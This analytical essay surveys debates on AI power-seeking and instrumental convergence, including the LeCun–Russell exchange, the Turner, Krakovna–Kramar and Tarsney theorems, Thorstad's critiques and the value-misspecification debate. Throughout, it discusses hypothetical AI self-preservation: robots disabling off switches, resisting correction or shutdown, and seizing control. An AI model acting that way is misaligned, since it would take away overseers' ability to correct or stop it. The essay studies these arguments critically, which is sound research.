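The discussion became more productive when it turned to how well people can choose objectives. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that did not share our values. Russell replied that "we are doing, all the time", citing social media systems that choose content to maximise clicks. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought an objective would need more caveats than designers could add, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

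In the coffee robot example, LeCun expected designers to include the right penalties or add them in time, while Russell expected them to miss some. A robot penalized for hurting people could still hide its off switch, and if it were penalized for that too, it could still lock the door. Russell proposed that AI systems remain uncertain about what people want and avoid interfering with anything whose value is unclear to them.

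Both men used Facebook as evidence. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had changed course again when other problems appeared. Russell answered that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports Russell's view that a capable company can easily choose a bad objective. It also supports LeCun's view that the company can correct its choice, but only for a system that could not resist correction, and the two men were arguing about systems that might.

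LeCun ended by saying he thought they might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective people could not modify.

Yoshua Bengio, who tried to summarise both sides fairly, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's survival. They may also have disagreed about whether the chance was that high, since Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and simply putting them into a machine. Bengio worried that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes become more damaging and leave less time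 to react.

The researcher Alex Turner, who later proved theorems about power-seeking, criticized the discussion more harshly in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought everyone was confused. He thought they should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal for a system, or that the system learns to seek it, given their beliefs about its likely objectives. That would have kept Russell from relying on a single hand-picked model and made LeCun and Zador say how often their safeguards would fail.

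Two weeks after LeCun and Russell's exchange, The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) introduced it with the question "will AI rise up and murder us all?" A question about updating objectives would have been less catchy but much closer to what they still disagreed about.

### Hinton and LeCun, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, told a conference in Las Vegas that AI systems "will very quickly develop two subgoals, if they're smart", namely survival and greater control. Fortune (2025) also quoted him as saying there is good reason to believe that "any kind of agentic AI" (AI that acts to reach goals) will try to stay alive.

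Hinton kept the most important part of Bostrom's argument by calling survival and control subgoals, and "if they're smart" is a fair summary of Bostrom's condition about intelligence. But he changed Bostrom's "many" agents to "any kind" of agentic AI, and "likely" to "will very quickly". He also left out the situations in which seeking more control would not be worthwhile.

In its own summary, Fortune attributed the danger to AI's "desire to continue to function and gain power". A second Fortune article (2025) said Hinton expected "a strong desire to survive". A subgoal lasts only as long as it serves some other goal, but a strong desire to survive sounds like part of the AI's character, and the critics deny that it is. Hinton's proposed remedy, giving AI "maternal instincts" towards people, may have encouraged the reporters to describe the problem in human terms too.

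LeCun has continued to argue against the idea that AI would have a built-in desire to dominate. According to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), an interviewer asked him about "world domination" by superintelligence at a conference near Delhi in February 2026. He replied that people want to dominate because they are social animals, and that machines will want to "only if we hardwire it into them", which "we won't do".

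As a statement about final goals, this is compatible with everything Bostrom wrote in 2012, but it is an incomplete answer to instrumental convergence because an AI might seek control even if nobody hardwired a desire for it. LeCun had addressed this possibility in 2019 with his arguments about safeguards and objectives that people can update. The reported answer includes only the part about human nature, perhaps because the question was about domination or because the reporter left out the rest.

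Bengio has moved closer to Hinton's view. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he warned of self-preservation in agentic AI and proposed using AI systems without goals of their own to monitor it. This resembles LeCun's suggestion of a second machine to restrain the first, except that Bengio's monitor would not be an agent and so should not acquire subgoals.

### The step that both sides skip

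A supporter who says that any AI will seize power and a critic who says that an AI would need a human urge to do so both skip the comparison between p and r + c. The supporter assumes that a useful thing is always worth its cost. The critic assumes that only a built-in urge could make an AI pursue power so persistently, and reasonably points out that nobody plans to give an AI such an urge. Each can find the other's version in print and reply to it without addressing how large the costs would be.

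Some supporters now try to prevent this misunderstanding. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that a machine can pursue an objective doggedly without a "human-like feeling of determination", just as the chess computer Deep Blue played without any passion for chess. This version of the argument doesn't rely on a human urge, but a machine can pursue its objective doggedly and still find that seizing power is a bad way to achieve it.

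Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent has to protect its goals, which is one of the means on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. *The Basic AI Drives* and *The Superintelligent Will* both predict that an agent will usually do so, because it is more likely to achieve its goals if it still has them later. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that this does not follow, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to take the necessary means to any goal it has. Omohundro's example of a chess robot suggests a reply. When the robot chooses, it still has the goal of playing chess and can foresee that it will play less if it changes that goal. The dispute is about whether the robot would be irrational to make the change anyway.

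Restoring the omitted drawbacks does not always make the argument less worrying. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and which cooperates with people as long as that gets it more digits. If it later expected more digits from destroying humanity, he wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The coffee robot could change in the same way. If there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off and a 5% chance that tampering with the switch backfires, it leaves the switch alone. If a more capable model with the same goal can reduce the risk of backfiring to 0.1%, it disables the switch. Someone who had tested only the first model could have concluded that it had no incentive to stay on.

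## Theorems about power-seeking: from optimal policies to trained systems

Alex Turner thought that Russell and LeCun should have debated how often seeking power is optimal for a system, given the objectives it might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues posed this question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, revised and published in 2021). They proved that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Turner himself and later writers have described the result in ways that make it sound like a forecast about trained AI.

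### What the theorem covers

The setting is a Markov decision process, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot, with a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible expected reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. The agent looks only one step ahead when γ is 0, and the distant future counts almost as much as the next step when γ is close to 1.

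Turner and his co-authors defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from s onwards. The formula averages over many possible reward functions. It subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

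The definition of power does not refer to other people. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can move to the better of two states and stay there, its starting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, the power is 3/4.

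The researchers used symmetries in the environment to compare options without knowing the reward function. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything on the left plus something extra. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right better. Therefore, among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, those that favour left never outnumber those that favour right.

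This is what "most" means in the paper. It allows a tie, so in the weakest case "most" is only half.

Exact copies of this kind are hard to find in realistic environments. The main result about shutdown therefore covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, because the requirements for them are looser. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final states reachable. Most ways of assigning rewards to those states make staying alive the better choice, though few resemble the game's real score.

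### A case small enough to count

Imagine a robot that can either switch itself off or walk into a hall with doors to three rooms, A, B and C. Once it enters a room it stays there, and it cares only about the long run. The four final outcomes are shutdown and the three rooms.

1. Assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. There are 24 ways to do this.
2. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, because the other three rewards can go to the rooms in six different orders.
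3. In the remaining 18, the best outcome is one of the rooms, so the robot should walk into the hall.

The share that favours the hall is 18/24, or 3/4. The answer is the same if the four rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, since each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. A robot that looked only one step ahead would compare shutdown with the hall itself, and the probability would fall to 1/2.

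It doesn't follow that a trained AI has a 75% chance of seeking power. The 75% is a share of possible reward functions, and designers do not pick theirs at random, as Garfinkel pointed out about aeroplanes. If they were 27 times as likely to end up with any given arrangement that favours shutdown as with any given one that doesn't, the probability of entering the hall would be

18 / (18 + 6 × 27) = 10%.

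Designers who wanted a busy robot might push it towards 100% instead. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The calculation also assumes that the robot acts optimally, but a trained robot might never discover the hall. Another assumption is that the reward describes what the robot is trying to achieve, which Turner later came to doubt. "Seeking power" here means walking into a hall, even if the rooms are empty, and the model contains nobody for the robot to harm. The researchers conjectured that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but admitted that they did "not yet formally understand if, when, or why" such policies disempower others.

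Even inside the model, the optimal move can lead to less power. In one small environment from the paper's appendix, an agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, moving to the less powerful state is optimal two times out of three, because seeking more power can be a detour.

### Dropping the requirement of optimality

Real systems are rarely optimal, so the next step was to find out how much the result depended on optimality. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* showed that the result requires only a weaker property, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to choose from the first set, rearranging them can make it choose from the second.

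One of their examples is a procedure with a dial numbered from 1 to 6. It chooses outcome A if the dial is at 1 and something from set B otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to B, although the procedure doesn't maximise anything. A procedure that always chooses A, whatever its settings, is not retargetable. Turner has pointed out elsewhere that a system trained only to imitate people is also hard to retarget in this way, because its method is biased towards what people already do.

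The 2022 paper also gives a more precise count. In the robot's case, swapping shutdown's reward with that of A, B or C turns each of the six arrangements that favour shutdown into one that favours a room. No two swaps give the same result, so arrangements that favour the hall outnumber the others by at least three to one. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that they would not be outnumbered.

The result applies even to an agent that chooses its final outcome at random. A Pac-Man who picked a random final state and then set out to reach it would usually have to survive for a long time first, whereas one who made random moves would soon run into a ghost.

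Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, since people want AI that they can direct to many different tasks. They attributed retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the resulting system. Their "most" therefore still refers to settings that trainers could choose, and they don't show which ones trainers will choose.

### What a trained agent does in a new situation

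Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to close part of this gap. They considered a trained agent facing a choice about shutdown that it never met in training. The agent's training rewards fit many possible goals, just as labelled photographs of smiles fit more than one rule for recognising happiness. These goals all match the rewards given in training but can differ in any other situation.

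The proof again works by swapping. It starts with a goal that fits the training data and makes shutdown attractive, then swaps the value that goal places on shutdown with the value it places on some other state that the agent can keep returning to. Training never involved either state, so the new goal fits the data equally well, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

In this model the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, while it can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, so a shutdown reward of 5 would not make the agent stop. In the 2021 model, by contrast, an agent that has shut down keeps receiving the reward for that state forever. The agent's reluctance to shut down therefore comes partly from how the model represents being off.

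This is closer to the question people care about, because it varies the goals that one agent might have learned instead of the reward functions that designers might have written. But it assumes that the agent has learned a goal of this kind. Turning a count of goals into a probability also requires knowing which goals training tends to produce, among those that fit the data, and training methods may strongly favour some of them.

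### How the results were retold

The 2021 paper ends by cautioning that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner was less cautious in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the abstract, he writes that his theorems suggest "the agent would very probably resist correction", because most of the goals it could have conflict with ours. He adds in the introduction that the "vast majority" of objective functions favour plans that avoid shutdown.

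"Vast majority" is defensible in a rich environment. If the robot's hall had a thousand doors instead of three, the share of arrangements favouring the hall would be 1,000 out of 1,001. "Very probably" is a different claim, because it treats a share of possible functions as the probability that an actual agent will behave a certain way. Turner wrote "suggest", and he may have had other reasons for the forecast, but the forecast is not part of the theorems.

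Later technical papers made smaller changes. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in their abstract that the earlier result holds "in fully observable environments". They didn't mention the symmetries there, though they said in their introduction that only some environments have the right structure. Krakovna and Kramar wrote that most reward functions "incentivize reinforcement learning agents to take power-seeking actions". They were partly justified in leaving out "optimal", since they also cited the 2022 extension, but they left out the conditions on the environment too.

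Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* states the theorem correctly in its summary, but the next sentence describes the paper as showing that a tendency to seek "resources and power" emerges "mathematically from the structure of many realistic environments". The claim about resources was a conjecture, and Turner et al. had warned that many real tasks do not meet their assumptions.

Critics have overstated the result too. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that theorists offered these theorems "aiming to formally prove that artificial agents will be power-seeking", and objects that the theorems fail to do so. But the 2021 paper had said that it did not prove this.

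The same issue came up in 2023, after AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about AI risk also known as Stampy, published a summary of the theorems. A reader objected that the theorems establish something "weaker than proving that an agent will likely seek power". In the reader's view, they show only that someone who picks agents from a certain collection will mostly pick agents that seek power. If the designers have already chosen one reward function, their agent's behavior doesn't depend on what agents with other reward functions would have done.

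The summary's author agreed, "if we constrain ourselves to Turner's work", but defended the broader presentation. Both thought Krakovna and Kramar's result applies more directly to individual trained agents, and the author called it "a nice improvement" that the proof no longer involves picking reward functions at random. The reader argued that the count still depends on how many states of each kind the model contains, and that it would fail if training favoured some goals over others. The author invited suggested edits, and the reader offered to add a short caveat.

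The author was right that the later paper supports a stronger claim than the earlier ones. But that claim depends on its own assumptions, and readers of a summary that presents all the theorems together can easily attribute the strongest conclusion to the best-known paper.

### Turner's second thoughts

Turner's views about what his theorems meant changed more than once. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for building the kind of AI we want, and cited the power-seeking paper as part of his reason. He was then using the theorems to argue against building maximisers, and was not yet questioning whether they described trained systems.

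He later added a note to the paper itself, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, saying that it "assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals". The assumption more or less holds for a chess program rewarded only for winning, but it fails in other cases. In the abstract of the version with the note, agents seek power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them", where the version without it has "in pursuit of their objectives".

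Turner and Tadepalli explain the reasoning in a footnote. During training, reward strengthens whatever in the network led to it. That does not guarantee that the trained network will try to get reward, especially in situations unlike those it trained on. A dog trained with biscuits may end up liking walks, its owner, or the sound of the biscuit tin. If trained systems also end up with goals other than reward, a theorem based on counting reward functions may not apply to those goals.

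Turner made a broader concession in an online discussion. Another researcher had argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. The researcher said that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that it resembles a cheat sheet more than a skill, because it lists the best move in every situation and so is a poor guide to how a system that had to learn would behave. Turner at first defended his approach as a simplified problem to solve before the harder one.

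He later returned to the exchange and wrote that the other researcher had been "very right". He called his failure to listen "a serious error" that had made his work much less influential than it could have been. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about systems that plan towards goals of their own, but not about optimal policies for a reward function. Elsewhere he has written that the 2021 paper confuses rewards with goals "super strongly", and the 2022 paper less so.

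In his dissertation, Turner put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, unless the field changed course. By September 2024, he was less pessimistic about the technical problem. He had said in the dissertation that he would not lay out his full case for the 70% estimate there, so abandoning it does not by itself count against the theorems. But anyone who cites the dissertation's stronger sentences as Turner's view should know that he has since revised it.

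### Thorstad's challenges

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raised five challenges to the theorems.

1. "Premise shifting": they prove something other than what the argument for catastrophe needs.
2. "The wise fool problem": they treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning.
3. "Designer neutrality": they make almost no assumptions about what designers will do.
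4. "Threat durability": some of the dangers they identify may have easy technical fixes.
5. "Amorality": they consider agents with little moral understanding or motivation.

The complaint about wise fools seems the weakest, because a theorem about optimal policies covers any agent that acts optimally, however sophisticated its thinking. If anything, the theorem assumes too much intelligence. The complaint about designers is sound, but Turner and his co-authors had largely conceded it when they wrote that designers try to choose good reward functions.

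On amorality, Thorstad is right that nobody should assume a superintelligent AI would fail to understand why disempowering people is wrong. To show that today's systems already understand such things, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence of understanding but weak evidence about motivation, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show what an agent with real tools would do.

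Premise shifting is the easiest challenge to confirm. Thorstad distinguishes between the claim that power would help with many goals, the claim that many agents would pursue it, and the claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but not enough to make robbing a bank worthwhile, even with no risk of getting caught. The 2021 theorem shows that avoiding shutdown is optimal for many reward functions, which is much weaker than the last claim.

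An older theorem comes closer to real conflict. As Thorstad describes it, in 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagined a universe divided into regions, with an agent that allocates resources among them. The agent doesn't mind stripping a region it is indifferent to, and it strips any region whose resources would do more for its goals elsewhere. People living in such a region would lose those resources. But the result depends on how the agent weighs regions against each other, so it doesn't settle whether a trained AI would be indifferent to the places where people live.

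The challenge about durability is the most fundamental because it is an objection to the counting itself. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. The example of the robot in the hall shows how much the result depends on how the outcomes are described.

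| Final outcomes | Chance that the best one lies beyond the hall |
|---|---|
| One shutdown state and three rooms | 3/4 |
| One shutdown state and one outcome called "still running" | 1/2 |
| Nine dreams and three rooms | 1/4 |

Thorstad argues that defenders have two options. They can accept that agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could remove the danger by building one. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much alike and value them equally, in which case counting states was never a reliable guide. The reader who criticised the AISafety.info summary had similarly argued that adding a thousand times as many shutdown states would weaken the result accordingly.

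Defenders should take the second option, which preserves more of their argument than Thorstad suggests. Developers mostly want AI to achieve things in the outside world, such as writing software or running a warehouse. How well a system met such a goal would depend on differences between the rooms, not on which sheep it was counting. If it values all nine dreams equally, they count as one outcome, and the figure returns to 3/4. The system would have no particular reason to choose Dreamland, so Dreamland is not an easy fix either.

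But this reply assumes that the system has goals about the outside world, and that those goals don't include a strong preference for letting people switch it off. The assumption is plausible for many systems, but it is based on what developers are trying to build, not on the mathematics. So Thorstad is right that the count cannot support the conclusion without further evidence about goals.

The 2026 version of the critique keeps the challenges about premises and durability and adds another, "motivational inertness". The objection is that an agent acts on its own values, so its behaviour doesn't depend on whether most rearrangements of those values would favour staying on. This objection holds when we know what the agent values. When we don't, the rearrangements can represent our uncertainty, but only if we have some reason to think they are about equally likely.

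### Formal work in 2025 and 2026

A limited search for newer formal work found only Thorstad's revised critique and a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney agrees with the critics that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and tries to supply one. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. It maximises expected utility, but its goals can rank the outcomes in any order. This avoids the earlier theorems' assumption that the agent adds up rewards over time.

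Tarsney represents complete ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing them at random, so that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities swapped around. The 24 arrangements in the robot's case were equally likely for the same reason. He then shows that power, under several definitions, is useful to some degree for most goals, and concludes that the familiar claim has "at least an element of truth".

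The paper also proves that no definition that makes power useful for most goals can rank every pair of options by power. For example, whether a fortune or control of a satellite network would help an agent more may depend on what the agent wants. When two options can't be ranked, knowing that agents tend to seek power doesn't help predict which one an agent will choose.

That problem shrinks as the available power becomes absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most prefers, so no other option could serve its goals better. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to agents with a good chance of near-total control than to agents choosing between modest advantages.

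Critics can still ask how the agent would get that control. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Gallow has also found formally that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but argues that disempowering people could close some off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney assigns agents random goals, so his results describe what we should expect if we know nothing about how an agent was made. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and says it is unclear whether training away unwanted tendencies will be hard. The current formal work therefore supports a presumption that power is useful to an agent with unknown goals, especially if the agent could gain almost all of it. It doesn't provide a probability that a trained system will seek power, because that depends on which goals training produces.

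## The AI that misunderstands its orders: a dispute over a weaker argument

The theorems about power don't show which goals training produces. Critics of AI risk arguments often try to settle part of that question by appealing to intelligence. They say that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would also be clever enough to understand what we meant, so it would never bury us in paperclips because of a badly worded order. Their argument has four steps.

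1. An AI could defeat humanity only if it were extremely intelligent.
2. An extremely intelligent AI would understand what people meant by their instructions.
3. An AI that understands what people meant will do it.
4. Therefore, no AI will destroy humanity by carrying out an instruction in a way that nobody intended.

The best-known writers who worry about AI accept the first two steps and reject the third. Critics often leave the third step unstated, perhaps because it usually holds for people. An employee who understands a request but does something horrible instead must be malicious, and few people expect a machine to be malicious.

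### Loosemore, Mitchell and Andreessen

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had made the objection by 2013. Supporters of the classic argument had imagined an AI that is given the goal of making people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore answered that dumb AIs "are not an existential threat", because a machine confused enough to do this would also not know which end of a weapon to point at its enemy.

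Loosemore later made a subtler argument in a paper that *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists as *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip: Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, and he presented it on LessWrong in 2015. It concerns an AI that knows that fallible people wrote its goal and that its plan appals them, but goes ahead because it treats its own conclusions as certain. He called this assumption the "doctrine of logical infallibility" and argued that such a machine would be incoherent.

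In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that Bostrom and Russell seem to imagine a superintelligent AI "without any basic humanlike common sense". That objection is about understanding. Her second is about motivation. She argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that "pure rationality" can exist apart from emotions and cultural biases. This supports the missing third step, because it gives a reason to expect that a machine with human understanding would also have something like human values. Her evidence comes from human minds, however, and an AI may work differently. A reader on a forum suggested a version that doesn't rely on psychology, which is that developers train AI on things people have made, so it would be hard to produce a system with no human values at all.

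The investor Marc Andreessen took the objection to a much larger audience on Lex Fridman's podcast. He argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine to be both brilliant and foolish. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of Fridman's guests into numbered premises. They list this contradiction among Andreessen's premises.

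The list of premises is itself a retelling, in language models' words rather than Andreessen's. Two models separately summarised each part of the podcast conversation and combined the parts, and a third merged the two summaries. The models then extracted chains of premises from the merged summary. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 such chains without reservation, but they compared the chains with the summaries, so they would not have noticed any change made when the models summarised the podcast.

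The method is still useful here because it also identifies premises that speakers leave out. Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise in the arguments for 76% of the conclusions they studied. They also found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, and less often about current facts or values. The missing third step, that understanding an intention will lead a machine to act on it, is a claim about causes.

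### The reply about the genie

Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), answered Loosemore in September 2013 with the essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. It gave supporters their standard reply. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand a wish, probably better than the person making it, but he argued that knowing what people want is different from having the goal of providing it. A con artist, for example, understands what his victims want but doesn't aim to give it to them.

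An example with invented numbers shows when understanding would help. Suppose an AI can put everyone on a dopamine drip or leave them alone, and leaving them alone scores 0. If its goal is pleasure, the drip scores 10, and people's protests don't change the score. Now suppose its goal is whatever its programmers meant by "happy", and let q be the probability it assigns to their having meant a life that people would approve of. In that case the drip scores −100, while it still scores 10 if they meant pleasure. The expected score of the drip is

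10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q.

The AI chooses the drip only if q is below 1/11, or about 9%, and hearing people protest should raise q far above that. The AI's understanding therefore protects people, but only because someone has already given it the goal of doing what they meant.

One critic, whom Bensinger quoted, wrote that if the AI knows what you really mean, you can program it to "make paperclips in the way that I mean". Bensinger replied that programmers have to write the goal while the AI is still too simple to understand such an instruction, so they can't ask the superintelligence how to build the machine it will grow out of. He also thought that defining "what I mean" in code might be as hard as defining human values.

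Unlike the distinction between knowing and caring, this part of his reply depends on when machines learn to understand people. If a system understands English long before it is powerful enough to be dangerous, programmers could use that understanding when they set its goal.

When Loosemore presented his later paper, supporters mostly gave him the same answer. The reply *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains that the AI Yudkowsky has in mind is not certain of its conclusions. It listens to the protests and understands that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but nobody programmed it to do what they want. Loosemore complained that people were repeating the statement his paper had tried to show was incoherent. He was right that repeating it doesn't refute him, but the example of the drip suggests an answer. An AI whose goal is pleasure can take full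 account of the protests and still go ahead, because they are evidence about what the programmers wanted, not about how much pleasure the drip produces.

### Genies, brooms and King Midas

The AI that takes its orders too literally appears in warnings about AI risk, so critics did not invent it. Bostrom warned in 2003 that a superintelligence might grant a careless wish, and Russell has often compared a badly chosen objective to the wish of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. In Ovid's version, the god who grants the wish understands it and regrets that Midas did not ask for something better. Many people remember such tales as being about a stupid or malicious servant, although this one is about a bad request.

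Nate Soares of MIRI told a similar story in a 2017 talk. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, explaining that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares likewise wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", although the program may fit human intentions poorly. He meant a formal objective written by a programmer, but the audience at his talk had just seen a servant follow an order literally.

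Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) was the text that later caused the most trouble. In it, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that keeps resetting time until something you specify happens. It doesn't understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set its controls to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky.

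If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Every new restriction leaves another terrible outcome possible, because you also care about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else that you never mentioned. Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He concluded that a genie would be safe only if it judged outcomes by all the same standards as you, and that you could then simply ask it to do what you should wish for.

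### Barnett's argument

GPT-4 discussed morality sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Many people said this refuted Yudkowsky, and his defenders answered that he had never doubted a machine could understand human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) agreed with the defenders on this point but thought GPT-4 should change their minds about another.

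Barnett distinguished between three achievements:

- An AI *understands* human values if it can predict what people would approve of.
- People have *specified* human values if they have an explicit function that tells them how good any outcome is and that they could put into a machine.
- An AI *cares* about human values if it acts to bring about outcomes that score well on that function.

An AI that understands our values could still lie about them or say nothing, so understanding isn't enough for specification. But GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked whether an outcome was good or bad, about as reliably as an ordinary person. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to use such models' answers as the function they needed. He argued that MIRI's writers had expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them, and that specifying them now looked easier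 than those writers had said. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

He had good evidence that they expected specification to be hard. MIRI's reference page named the complexity of human values as a central difficulty in identifying them. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In the talk about the broom, Soares divided the critical work between learning the right objective and making sure the AI pursued it.

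Barnett also reread Bensinger's essay and found that its slogan had changed meaning. In 2013 the genie exactly followed a utility function its programmers had written and "didn't care" what they had intended. By 2023, people were using the slogan for an AI that understands our values but fails to acquire them as its goal. In the terms used for the paperclip story, the essay is mostly about outer misalignment, while the later use is closer to inner misalignment. Bensinger's summary, that programmers must make the AI "already care" about safety, is vague enough to describe both.

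### What MIRI's writers replied

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He wrote that the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get right. He compared GPT-4's understanding to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but better bearings are no reason to expect it to work.

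Barnett answered that he had never said MIRI thought understanding would be hard, and that his post had explicitly denied saying so. He suspected Yudkowsky was answering a "stock character" standing for everyone who did say it. This seems a fair description of how Yudkowsky's reply began, although Yudkowsky's point about preferences does bear on Barnett's argument. Barnett later admitted that he had added a clarifying paragraph to the post after the replies. He said the original version already made essentially the same point elsewhere, but anyone who reads the current post is judging the replies against a clearer text than the one MIRI's writers saw.

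Bensinger conceded more, saying that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would become so good with language so early, and that this had changed some of their views. But he denied that it solved a major part of the problem, and asked for specific ways in which it would help people control a superintelligence. He said the main difficulty had always been aiming an AI at any chosen goal, and that choosing the right one was "a smaller but nontrivial additional step". Soares held a similar view. In a remark Barnett quoted, he recalled people arguing that an AI could of course learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, and that the hard part was "making it care".

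A participant who found the exchange confusing tried to summarize both sides, saying that Yudkowsky thought human values were too complicated for an AI to acquire by chance, and that Barnett thought a very short program could now point to them by asking GPT what is good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. A defender of MIRI objected that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower and less informed than the AI asking for advice, whereas a language model could be part of that AI and share all its knowledge.

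Another researcher argued that how easy it is to point to human values matters only in comparison with other goals. Suppose that each extra bit of information needed to pick out a goal halves the chance that training will produce it. If, to use invented numbers, human values take 500 bits and a rival goal takes 490, the rival is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. A system that understands the world better might need only 30 bits for human values and 20 for the rival, but the rival's advantage would be the same. GPT-4 is good evidence that human values now take far fewer bits to pick out, but not that the gap between them and rival goals has closed. The gap could have closed, since the model learned from human writing, or it could have widened.

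### What the old texts support

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to object that people were citing the post as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that its example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He said the post is about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much information people would have to get into an AI's preferences.

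The text supports him on the main point. The Outcome Pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English, so the story involves no misunderstanding. Bensinger's essay and MIRI's 2017 research agenda also say plainly that a superintelligence could work out what people intended and still not do it. Reports that these writers expected a superintelligence to lack common sense are wrong.

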